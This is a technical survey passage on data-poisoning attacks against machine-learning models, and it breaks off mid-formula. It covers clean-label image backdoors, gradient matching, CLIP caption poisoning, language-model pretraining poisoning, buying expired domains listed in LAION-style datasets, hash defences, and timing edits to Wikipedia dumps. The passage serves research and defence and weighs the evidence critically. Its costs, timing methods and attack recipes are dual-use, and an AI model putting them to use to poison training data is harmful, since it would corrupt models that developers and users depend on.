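The attacker adds the trigger to x_adv and keeps the true label y. The model learns the trigger because the image's usual features are obscured, which makes the trigger the easiest way to classify it. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300, measured as a straight-line distance over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. This equals a change of about 5 per value, on a scale from 0 to 255, if spread evenly. They found the labels plausible on every image they inspected. With 75 of these images, the attack exceeded a 50% success rate on half of the classes.

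Those tests used a clearly visible patch and left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping and flipping images during training. Augmentation makes a patch in one corner nearly useless, but repeating the patch in all four corners restores the attack. A fainter patch requires more poisoned images, and the attack needed at least 300 (0.6%) when it used a faint patch in all four corners and training included augmentation. The attacker can still show the finished model a full-strength patch, which raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint patch had worked more than 20% of the time.

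This attacker generally knows the architecture and training procedure and has access to similar data. Turner and colleagues also tested an attacker who designed the poison with a different architecture and a different image dataset. That attack was less effective, but it still worked much better than adding the trigger alone.

### Gradient matching

Feature collision works poorly when training starts from random parameters, because it depends on the network staying roughly the same during retraining. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by manipulating the gradients used in training. At each step, the training software computes a gradient, which describes how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on a batch of examples. If the target image were in the data with the attacker's label, its gradient would move the model towards giving the target that label.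 The attacker can't insert a mislabelled image, so they alter correctly labelled images until the images' combined gradient points in a similar direction.

Let g_t be the gradient for the target image with the attacker's label, and g_p the sum of the gradients for the poisoned images with their own, correct labels. The attacker minimises

B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. When B is below 1, a small enough training step on the poisoned images also makes the wrong answer for the target slightly more likely. Geiping and colleagues prove that every training step reduces the attacker's loss if the steps are small enough and the gradient of the whole training set stays aligned in this way with the attacker's gradient. They can't guarantee this alignment,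 because they compute it for one trained model, and the developer's model passes through many other states during training. In the poisoned network they tracked, the alignment stayed positive throughout training.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 500 training images (1%), changing no colour value by more than 16 out of 255. ResNet-18, a widely used network, then misclassified the target in 90% of trials, even though the developer trained it from scratch. Feature collision succeeded in 1.25% of trials under the same conditions. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, altering 0.05% of them by at most 8 per colour value gave an 80% success rate.

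The attacker knows the architecture but not the starting parameters, the order of the batches or the random crops and flips. The poison still has to be designed to survive crops and flips. Against a developer who used them, poison designed this way succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 32.5% for poison that ignored them. In a small test with an unknown model, Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on the customer's data. They had altered pixel values by up to 32, a large change, in 0.1% of the images. In five runs with one target, the wrong label was always among the model's top five guesses but came first only once.

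### Retests under common conditions

Each of these attacks did well in the setting its inventors chose. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reproduced four clean-label attacks as closely as they could, then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials for most tests. The four were feature collision, the label-consistent backdoor, and two attacks related to feature collision, called convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor. Convex polytope surrounds the target with several poisons in the network's internal representation. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses poisons that the network confuses with images carrying the trigger, so the trigger never appears in the training data.

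The last column of the table gives results from a standard test on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker alters 500 images (1%) by at most 8 and the developer trains from scratch. The results are averages over three architectures, and the attacker has access to only one of them.

| Attack | Close to the original setup | Against ResNet-18 | Changes of at most 8 | Standard test, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
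| Feature collision | 92% | 4% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 88% | 80% | 0.7% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 80% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 18% | 59% | 2.7% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |

Feature collision weakened the most. Shafahi and colleagues had used a small variant of AlexNet, an old network few developers would now choose, and switching to ResNet-18 defeated the attack. Convex polytope still worked on ResNet-18 because its inventors had used that network, but its success rate fell to 16% when the attacker didn't know the architecture.

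Feature collision works best when the developer only retrains an existing network, so testing it on a network trained from scratch may seem unfair. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore ran a second standard test, in which the developer retrains the last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. Feature collision succeeded 22% of the time when the attacker had the developer's exact network and 7% when they didn't. Bullseye Polytope, a later refinement of convex polytope, was the best attack in this setting, and its rates differed tenfold, at 85% and 8.5%.

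Schwarzschild and colleagues' retest of the label-consistent backdoor is good evidence that the attack is fragile, but it didn't include the best version. When they added random crops and flips, the attack's success rate fell from 86% to 1%. However, they had put the trigger in one corner, and Turner and colleagues had already reported that a one-corner trigger fails under augmentation and that a four-corner trigger survives. They also applied the limit of 8 to the trigger, while the faintest trigger Turner and colleagues tried had a strength of 16.

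Gradient matching did best, but its 26% is far below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported with changes of up to 16. In their own runs of the standard test, it averaged 30% across the three architectures. They had designed the poison using ResNet-18, and it reached 45% against that architecture but 8% against VGG11, which is built quite differently. Designing the poison against six models at once, two of each architecture, raised the average to 41%. An attacker who can only guess the architecture can therefore use more computing to make up for some of the missing knowledge.

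Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some "clean-label" images were visibly distorted. Feature collision had made one cat unrecognisable, and convex polytope had covered an airplane in heavy noise. A checker might well have thrown these out. The attacks on single images also depended on the exact target photograph. Flipping it left to right cut the success rate of feature collision to 7% and of convex polytope to 40%, which supports the earlier objection by Cinà and colleagues to such attacks.

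The percentages are also hard to compare. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% while enlarging the dataset from 500 images to 50,000. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the label-consistent backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. A small share of the whole dataset can also be a large share of one class, and these attacks usually take all their base images from one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.05% of the dataset equals half of an average class. Gradient matching takes all of those images from the class that the attacker wants the model to predict. To check how much of a class one attacker could plausibly supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. In general, no single source supplied many. Even someone who controlled a tenth of an average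 ImageNet class would control only 0.01% of the whole dataset.

### Who chooses the label

Shafahi and colleagues describe their poisons both as correctly labelled to an expert's eye and as needing no control over the labelling. The two properties go together when an honest person looks at each image and writes down what it shows. Elsewhere they can come apart, as these cases show:

| | A checker would accept the label | A checker would reject the label |
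|---|---|---|
| The attacker chooses the label | A contributor submits altered images with correct labels to a dataset whose curators check them | An annotator flips labels, or a web author gives a picture a false caption |
| Someone else fixes the label | A crawler collects an altered frog, and an annotator labels it "frog" | An attacker changes the picture at a web address that a dataset has already stored with a caption |

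In the bottom right-hand case, the attacker doesn't control the stored caption but can still create a false pair by choosing a picture that doesn't match it. Attacks on expired domains in LAION, a dataset of image addresses and captions, work this way.

An attacker who doesn't choose the label still has to predict it. Feature collision, for example, fails if the annotator discards the poisoned image as too blurry. How well an attacker can predict or influence labels depends on who does the labelling.

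Whether an attacker can control labels varies from one spam filter to the next. In the 2008 attack on SpamBayes, the attacker knew the label in advance and couldn't change it. But many filters also learn from users who report messages, and Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker may hold an account protected by the same filter and can then label messages too. When anyone can become a labeller, assuming that someone else sets the labels doesn't restrict the attacker much. One account's influence presumably depends on how the provider weighs its reports against those of other users.

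When antivirus engines label malware data, whether a label looks right hardly matters, because a person usually can't tell a harmful file from a harmless one by looking at it. An attacker may have a good idea of how the engines will label a file before submitting it. The engines also make mistakes, and an attacker who can anticipate one can get a wrong label into the training data without any control over labels.

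### Captions from the web

When a model learns from captioned pictures, an outsider can control both the picture and the caption. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of one network for images and one for text. Training makes their outputs similar for a picture and its own caption and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. To classify a new picture, the user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. The captions serve as labels, but they come from the web pages where the pictures appeared, and nobody reviews them.

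*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) assumes an attacker who supplies both the picture and the caption. To make the model classify an unrelated picture as a basketball, the attacker adds copies of the picture with captions about basketball. The captions have to vary because, if every copy had the same one, training could match the pair by changing the model's representation of the caption and not of the picture. With many different captions, it is simpler to change the representation of the picture.

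Carlini and Terzis trained models on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million captioned web images. Three poisoned image-caption pairs (0.0001% of the examples) made the model assign the attacker's chosen picture to the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000 possible classes, 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned ones succeeded 20% of the time. Backdoor attacks needed more poisoned examples, succeeding 50% of the time when 0.01% of the images (about 300) carried the trigger patch.

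These rates are far below the 1% or so that earlier clean-label backdoors typically needed. Carlini and Terzis considered 1% unrealistic for the dataset behind CLIP because the attacker would have to alter a million images. The new attack also requires much less knowledge. The attacker needs only plausible captions for the target class, which Carlini and Terzis found by searching the training dataset for the class name, and doesn't have to know the model's parameters or calculate gradients.

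By the usual definition this is a dirty-label attack, since a person who saw the pairs would reject the captions, but nobody reviews them in this pipeline. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that in many settings getting past automated checks may matter more than looking right to a human, and web captions seem to be one of them.

*CleanCLIP* (2023), a paper on removing backdoors from such models, gives some idea of how much an attacker gains by controlling the captions. It poisoned 1,500 of the 3 million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions (0.05%) with a trigger meant to make the model classify images as bananas. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time when the attacker also rewrote the captions, and 83.6% of the time when the attacker left the captions alone and put the trigger only on pictures that already had "banana" in the caption. The second version was much harder to detect.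 A method for picking out poisoned examples during training found about 65% of those with rewritten captions but only 3 of the 1,500 with original ones.

The 83.6% result is surprising because a trigger on correctly labelled images did almost nothing on CIFAR-10. The 1,500 images may be a large share of all the banana pictures in the dataset. These models were also poor at recognising objects, with about 19% accuracy on ImageNet, so a clear patch may have been more useful to them than the fruit. Neither explanation has been tested here. An attacker who can alter pictures but not captions still has a good chance against this kind of model. This matters because pictures are usually easier to change than captions in web-scale datasets, according to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025).

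### Text that supplies its own labels

Pretraining a language model removes the separate label altogether. For a text made up of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training reduces

loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2 to n

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Every token after the first is the target of one prediction and, except for the last, part of the input for the next. If the training text contains "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the target after "is" will be "Sydney", because the author wrote that and no annotator corrects it to "Canberra".

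Someone who adds a comment to another person's page controls the training targets within the comment but not the text before it, while the author of a whole document controls both. In post-training, labels are again separate from the text, because annotators and users judge the model's answers.

The terms "clean-label" and "dirty-label" don't apply well to such text. A false sentence might count as a dirty label, but much of what an attacker could want to teach isn't false. Praise for a product is an opinion, and insecure code can run correctly. It is more useful to ask whether a person or a filter would see anything wrong with the document. They might in the most direct attacks, such as that of Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents contain gibberish after the trigger phrase that anyone who opened one would notice.

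Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, tried to teach a model something that appears nowhere in its training data. They meant this as a defence, to let dataset owners find out whether someone had trained on their data. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and leaves them out of the dataset. Applying the idea of gradient matching to text, the owner then adds other texts whose training gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of the secret pair. Words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the researchers optimise a probability for each possible token at each position and then sample a text from those probabilities.

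Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens. The models learned the secrets even though poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and they showed no significant loss on standard benchmarks. For the largest model, the researchers put the probability of such a result without the poison below 10⁻⁵⁵.

That number is weaker evidence of control over the model than it looks. The test counts how often the secret tokens appear among the model's most likely guesses, for example its top 20. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a random token has a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20. If four single-token secrets all appear there, the probability of a coincidence is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, even if the model never chooses any of them as its first guess. Such a result is excellent evidence that someone used the dataset, but an attacker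 who wants the model to do something harmful needs more than a high ranking for the secret tokens. Inserting the secret pair directly worked better than the indirect method.

The poisoned texts are strings of unrelated words and fragments, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every one of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't try to make them readable, and they accept that a developer could easily filter them out. To use the method, the owner must also know the developer's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the model's architecture, and must first train a similar model on clean data. Poison designed on one model size transferred to the others, but Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test other tokenizers.

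*Winter Soldier* shows that a pretraining text need not contain the behaviour it teaches. It doesn't show that such a text can pass for ordinary prose, which an attacker would need if the developer filters for quality. Bouaziz and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on seemingly innocuous data undid a model's safety training, which is some evidence that harmless-looking text can have unwanted effects. That result may not carry over to pretraining, where any one outsider's text is a far smaller share of the data.

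## Buying expired domains that a dataset still lists

Attacks on models like CLIP need poisoned pictures in the training data, and an attacker can get them there by buying websites that the dataset's pictures came from. The holder of a domain name pays for a limited period, and if they stop paying, anyone else can register the name. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of ten popular datasets an outsider could control by buying lapsed domains, and what it would cost. They call the attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers saw one picture at an address and later users see another.

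### From a lapsed domain to a poisoned pair

The attack works only on datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, consists of about five billion image addresses, each with a caption. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies could raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION therefore publishes only the list, and each user downloads the images from the original websites.

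The list consists of pairs (uᵢ, cᵢ), where uᵢ is the address of a picture and cᵢ is its caption. The maintainers visited uᵢ at time tᵢ and saw the picture xᵢ. A user who visits at a later time tᵢ′ receives whatever the server sends that day, xᵢ′, which may differ from xᵢ. The user then trains on xᵢ′ with the original caption, as the pair (xᵢ′, cᵢ).

Suppose the list includes a picture from a small bakery's website:

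1. In 2021 the maintainers record the picture's address and its caption, "apple cake".
2. The bakery closes and stops paying for its domain, and the registration lapses.
3. An attacker goes through the public list, finds that the domain is for sale and registers it.
4. The attacker puts a photograph of a cat at the old address.
5. In 2023 a research group downloads the dataset and trains a model on the cat with the caption "apple cake".

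This is modification and not injection, and the resulting pair is mislabelled.

Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with little money and little skill. The attacker can read the public list of addresses but has no inside knowledge of the people who maintain or download it. They can't change captions, or add or remove addresses. They don't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, since every download gets the new pictures while they hold the domain. By contrast, someone who vandalises a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot has only a few minutes or hours. The attack works only if the victim doesn't check that each picture is the one the maintainers saw.

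This threat model leaves out attackers who hack a website, pay its owner to change a picture, or tamper with unencrypted traffic. These methods would let an attacker do more, but they are harder to measure than domain prices.

### Images per dollar

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in the ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres far apart. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned a "domain does not exist" response. To count as buyable, it also had to be on sale at a registrar. They left out domains held by squatters, who register lapsed names to resell them, because buying from squatters is often slow and expensive.

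A domain's price presumably depends little on how many of its images a dataset lists, so some domains are much better value than others. A $12 domain that hosts 6,000 listed images gives the attacker 500 images per dollar, while a $3,000 domain that hosts 60,000 gives only 20. Carlini and colleagues ranked the domains by this ratio and simulated buying from the top of the list until the budget ran out.

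The table shows what $1,000 would have bought at July 2023 prices. The shares are lower bounds from the paper. The last two columns come from multiplying those rounded shares by the size of each dataset, so they are approximate.

| Dataset | Year | Images listed | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 | $5 |
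| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 | $1.60 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 | 23 cents |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 38 cents |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 | 7 cents |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 | 0.5 cents |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 | 0.1 cents |
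| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 | 0.4 cents |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for $1,000, but its table gives 0.01% to 0.61%. The table is more reliable, since the range in the text seems to be left over from an earlier calculation with a budget of $10,000.

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, so the same money buys a larger share of the data, but these datasets are also small. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with people's names, $1,000 buys 0.32% of the dataset, which is fewer than 200 pictures. In LAION-2B-en, it buys a thirtieth of that share but more than a thousand times as many pictures. Which purchase is better for an attacker depends on whether the share or the number of pictures matters more.

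Carlini and colleagues' best-known estimate is that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is 40,800 images, or 680 per dollar. Over the whole $1,000, the average falls to 204 per dollar because the attacker first buys the domains that offer the most images per dollar. The claim is safest for LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which they name in the abstract, because in the caption of the cost graph they write only that it "often" costs this little. The percentage doesn't mean much for the smallest datasets, since 0.01% of PubFig is six pictures.

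These shares are much smaller than the 10% or more assumed in most of the image attacks that Cinà and colleagues surveyed. Someone who bought every expired domain in LAION-400M would control 0.71% of the dataset, still below the 1% used in the standard tests of clean-label attacks. Expired domains are therefore useful only for attacks that work at very low poisoning rates.

Even a new dataset can list expired domains. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, the day it was released, and found that an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, so some of the domains added first had expired before the maintainers published the list.

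### Poisoning a model without changing the captions

Carlini and Terzis had already shown that very low poisoning rates can be enough against CLIP-style models, but they let the attacker write the captions, which a domain buyer can't do. To test whether this matters, Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on LAION-400M, replacing images only in their own copy so that nobody else would be affected.

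The attacker in this test can only use captions whose images are hosted on domains that are for sale. The researchers picked ten ImageNet classes, such as apple, whose names each appeared in at least 1,000 captions attached to cheap domains they could buy. For each class, they replaced the images for 1,000 of those captions with one unrelated picture. They wanted the model to classify that picture as a member of the class, such as an apple.

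A second version of the attack attached each of ten harmless pictures to 1,000 captions from image-caption pairs that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe. The aim was to make the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag these pictures. The filter compares CLIP's representation of a picture with a list of unsafe concepts, so it depends on CLIP placing harmless pictures far from those concepts.

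The first attack worked for 60% of the pictures. For the second, the main text gives a success rate above 90% and the appendix gives 90%. A thousand images is 0.00025% of LAION-400M; the appendix gives 0.000025%, a tenth of the correct figure. At the prices above, $1,000 buys about 200 times as many images as one attack used.

These results are convincing evidence that the attacker doesn't need to control the captions, but the percentages are rough. Training a CLIP model on this much data is expensive, so Carlini and colleagues trained only one, with all twenty attacks in its training data. The 60% success rate is six pictures out of ten, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Together, the attacks used about 20,000 poisoned images, or 0.005% of the training data, and the researchers didn't test whether a single attack works equally well alone. They also didn't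 try fewer than 1,000 images per target, so the minimum needed could be much lower.

The cost of a real attack is hard to estimate from this test. The domains for all ten classes cost at most $1,000 together, which averages to at most $100 per target, or 10 cents per image. That upper limit is about twenty times the average price of the images that $1,000 buys in LAION-400M. An attacker who needs particular captions can't simply buy the cheapest domains, and may find too few suitable captions on the domains for sale if the subject is unusual. The test also put 1,000 copies of the same picture into the dataset, and a developer who removes duplicate images before training would presumably remove most of them.

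### Who still downloads the pictures

The attack only affects people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. If a lab downloaded LAION-400M in 2021, a domain sold in 2023 can't change the lab's copy or any model trained on it. If nearly everyone interested in a dataset downloads it soon after release, the attack will reach few people.

Carlini and colleagues tested this by registering six lapsed domains for each of the ten datasets, three chosen to cover as many listed images as possible and three chosen at random. They logged visits for a year from August 2022. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, which downloading programs skip.

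The server received about 15 million requests a month. Search engines and other crawlers also visit old domains, so the researchers needed a way to recognise people who were really downloading a dataset. They counted an IP address only if it met two conditions:

- It requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on the six domains, including at least one from each domain.
- At least half of its requests to those domains were for addresses in the dataset.

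For Conceptual Captions, these conditions cut 2,401 IP addresses to 64. Most of the downloaders plotted for Conceptual 12M also requested URLs in the order the dataset lists them. That order is random, so other visitors would be very unlikely to follow it by chance.

Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The monthly minimum ranged from 2, for one of the LAION datasets, to about 30 for Conceptual Captions. LAION-400M had at least 10 a month, so at that rate an attacker who spent $60 on its expired domains could expect to reach about 120 downloads in a year. Their numbers don't clearly support their claim that newer datasets attract more downloads. PubFig, from 2010, had at least 15 a month, about twice the minimum for LAION-2B-en.

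The true number of downloads is probably higher. Anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses could fail the 90% test, and anyone who fetched only part of the dataset would fail it. Partial downloads may be common, because people often build smaller datasets from the billion-image lists. LAION-Aesthetics, for instance, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. If an attacker poisoned 1,000 images, someone who fetched a random tenth of the list would get about 100 of them, but the poisoning rate would stay about the same.

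More recent work suggests that late downloads have continued. For *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), researchers were still crawling a list of 941 million image addresses from DataComp, which published its lists in 2023. At the time of one progress report, they had tried 372 million addresses and fetched 76.1% of them. Some of the rest may be on domains that anyone could now buy, though downloads fail for many other reasons.

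Another project, *Theia* (2026), collected 100,000 images from Incidents1M, which also distributes URLs instead of images. Its program replaced each dead link with another from the remaining 1.7 million. It checked for incomplete files and for error pages saved as images, but an intact picture of the wrong thing would pass those checks.

LAION's page for a cleaned version of LAION-2B-en showed 4,269 downloads in one month in mid-2026. That figure counts downloads of the list, and many people who downloaded it may never have fetched the images.

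The objection therefore reduces the number of likely victims but doesn't rule out the attack. It is strongest for companies that keep their own copies of the data, probably including the largest developers, and much weaker for university groups and small firms that start new projects from old lists. Download counts also don't show how many downloads led to a model that anyone used, and most probably didn't. But one late downloader who publishes a popular model can expose others, since nearly half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues fine-tuned models that someone else had trained.

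### The search for real attacks

Anyone could have carried out this attack for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone already had. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different pictures.

The researchers had the original images for Conceptual Captions and examined every domain that hosted more than ten of them. One domain fitted the pattern. Its new owner was a squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison of the files found two more candidates, but in both cases the original owner had briefly let the registration lapse and had since re-encoded the images.

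Anyone who downloaded Conceptual Captions at that point got adverts paired with the old captions. The squatter wasn't trying to poison a model, but this is the same kind of effect a poisoning attack has on a dataset.

LAION-400M was harder to search. By August 2022, nine months after its release, 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one image that no longer matched the original, and 183 million images had changed. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

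This is decent evidence against a large attack on either dataset before late 2022, but it doesn't rule out a small one on LAION-400M. A few thousand domains is about 0.1% of those with changed images, and an attack with 1,000 pictures spread over several domains could use ones ranked well below the top 700. The search also covered only two of the datasets and none of the years since.

### Checking each picture against a hash

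There is a simple defence. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing anything in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. When the maintainers first collect the picture xᵢ, they compute hᵢ = H(xᵢ) and publish it next to the address and the caption. The user's program later computes H(xᵢ′) and discards the picture unless

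H(xᵢ′) = hᵢ

An attacker who buys the domain can then delete pictures from the dataset but can't replace them.

If the maintainers compute the first hash from a fresh download on release day, it will validate whatever the server sends that day, including pictures from a domain that an attacker bought during the months of collection. COYO-700M shows that domains can lapse in that time.

The larger problem is that websites often alter their images for ordinary reasons, such as resizing or compressing them. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes. A user who enforced the hash check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online. Judging by the search for real attacks on the same dataset, practically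 all of the discarded images were harmless.

Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M included, stay nearly the same when a picture is resized or compressed. But an attacker can design a picture to match a given perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't think these hashes offer meaningful protection.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks, which seems right to us as a point about practice. They also conceded that maintainers have a decent reason to leave the checks out. When they warned LAION about the attack, LAION published hashes for LAION-400M but made them optional, because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure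 one.

### Hash checks and newer datasets by 2026

After the warnings, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, a free program that accounted for about three-quarters of the traffic to their domains. But three image datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

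Publishing hashes does little if nobody checks the downloaded files against them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes before the warnings (PubFig added them in a later version), but when Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one script per dataset could verify them.

Something similar may be happening with img2dataset. According to its PyPI page, which documents the current version, the program computes a SHA-256 hash of every image by default but doesn't compare it with a published one unless the user asks. The page recommends the comparison to people who want to be "extra safe", and warns that it rejects some images that are still good.

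*DataComp* (2023) is a more encouraging case. Its CommonPool dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs includes a SHA-256 hash for each image, which the documentation describes as a safeguard against poisoning. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that anyone who wants the images still has to scrape them from the web. DataComp's public instructions tell users to run a script based on img2dataset but don't mention checking the hashes, though the script might do this automatically.

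DataComp supplies scores for how well each picture matches its caption, and several of its standard filters select examples by these scores. The scores describe the original pictures, so if someone has since replaced a picture, the filter still uses the old picture's score. A developer who recalculates the scores after downloading would have a better chance of noticing a picture of a cat captioned "apple cake".

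Datasets are still commonly distributed as lists of web addresses. Re-LAION-5B, LAION's cleaned version of LAION-5B, is still a list of 5.5 billion links and captions. LAION also offers a newer dataset built on 1.3 billion video addresses, described in its *Open by default*. Expired domains should be less of a risk for the video dataset, because its addresses point to video platforms, which are unlikely to let their domains expire.

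The practice of publishing addresses instead of content has also spread to text datasets. For *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 122 million documents from the websites of German universities and other academic institutions. They published an index of addresses instead of the text because European law on redistributing such a collection is unsettled, and they cite LAION-5B as a precedent. Their download tool compares a hash of each extracted text with the hash in the index.

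In August 2026, 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDF files in a sample of the documents could be downloaded. The text exactly matched the stored version for only 5% of pages and 8% of PDFs, so a user who required exact matches would lose almost all of the sample.

For the PDFs, part of this loss arises because Idahl and colleagues hashed the extracted text instead of the raw file. Of the PDFs they could download, 56% were byte-identical to the archived file. But the software that reads text from page images doesn't always give the same result twice, and only 36% of the identical files produced the stored text. A hash of the raw file would have matched 23% of all the PDFs, nearly three times as many as the text hash did. This dataset is probably a poor target for domain buyers anyway, since the crawl was limited to about 150 domains belonging to established institutions.

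Maintainers can avoid this problem by hosting the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that does this, partly because other people can change the content at an open-web link. Its maintainers can distribute copies because they believe the images are in the public domain, which most images on the web are not.

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, calls split-view poisoning a viable threat from attackers with few resources. Its figures of $60 and $1,000 come from Carlini and colleagues, so they aren't independent confirmation, and the underlying prices are now more than three years old. The guidance recommends that maintainers publish hashes of the raw data and periodically download the data again to check for changes. It also recommends that users discard anything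 that fails the hash check, but doesn't discuss how much good data they would lose.

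## Editing pages just before a snapshot

Unlike the buyer of an expired domain, someone who vandalises a Wikipedia article usually has only a few minutes before another editor restores the old text. The vandalism can still reach a training set because developers often take Wikipedia's text from published copies of the whole encyclopedia, called dumps, rather than from the live site. Carlini and colleagues explain that Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its pages and regularly publishes dumps instead. A dump records each article as it stands at one moment, so it permanently keeps any vandalism that hasn't yet been removed.

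Carlini and colleagues call the deliberate use of this gap frontrunning poisoning. The attacker is again an outsider, who edits pages as anyone else can. Suppose the dump records article i at time tᵢ, and editors need a time Δ to notice and revert a bad edit. An edit made at time s ends up in the dump if

tᵢ − Δ ≤ s ≤ tᵢ

An attacker who edits at random moments will mostly miss this window, so the attack's success depends on how well they can predict tᵢ and how long Δ is.

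People who build training sets do use these dumps. The developers of BERT, an early language model, told anyone reproducing their results to download the latest one. The more recent Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, uses the English-language dumps of March 2025, according to *Wikipedia's political bias; "Ethical" LLMs accede to copyright owners' demands* (Clayoquot and Bayer, 2025). A bad edit in those dumps would be in every copy of the Common Pile, even if an editor had reverted it a minute later. Wikipedia text also reaches models through general web crawls, perhaps more often than through dumps, and the timing measurements below don't apply to crawls.

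### Predicting when the dump reaches an article

In 2022, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made a dump of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each dump took nearly a day and recorded different articles at very different times, so the date alone wasn't enough for an attacker to time an edit. But the process was regular. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its own block of articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed. Wikimedia also published live statistics on their progress. If one dump reached an article nine hours after it began, the next would probably reach it after about nine hours too.

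To find out how accurate such predictions could be, Carlini and colleagues needed to know when earlier dumps had recorded each article. Wikimedia doesn't publish those times, so they inferred them from which edits appeared in a dump and which came too late. Their estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Their predictions for the next dump were within about 30 minutes of the estimated time in most cases. Adding the two errors, they concluded that an attacker could predict the true time to within an hour on average.

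They also measured how long reverts took, using all edits to the English Wikipedia between January 2021 and June 2022. They identified reverts by words such as "revert" or "rv" in editors' comments, and assumed that each one undid the edit immediately before it. Half of the reverts came within about five minutes, but roughly 35% took more than half an hour and about 32% took more than an hour. This assumption underestimates the time whenever the vandalism was older than the latest edit.

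These times cover only reverted edits, which include honest mistakes as well as vandalism. A page full of gibberish would probably be reverted faster than average. A plausible false sentence might stay for months, and if nobody ever reverted it, it wouldn't be in the sample.

### The trade-off between too early and too late

An attacker who edits too late misses the dump, and one who edits too early gives other editors more time to revert. Carlini and colleagues therefore let the attacker shift every edit by the same amount, a, relative to the predicted time. The share of edits that reach the dump is then at least

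A(a) = (1/|D|) Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ(a)) · bᵢ(a)

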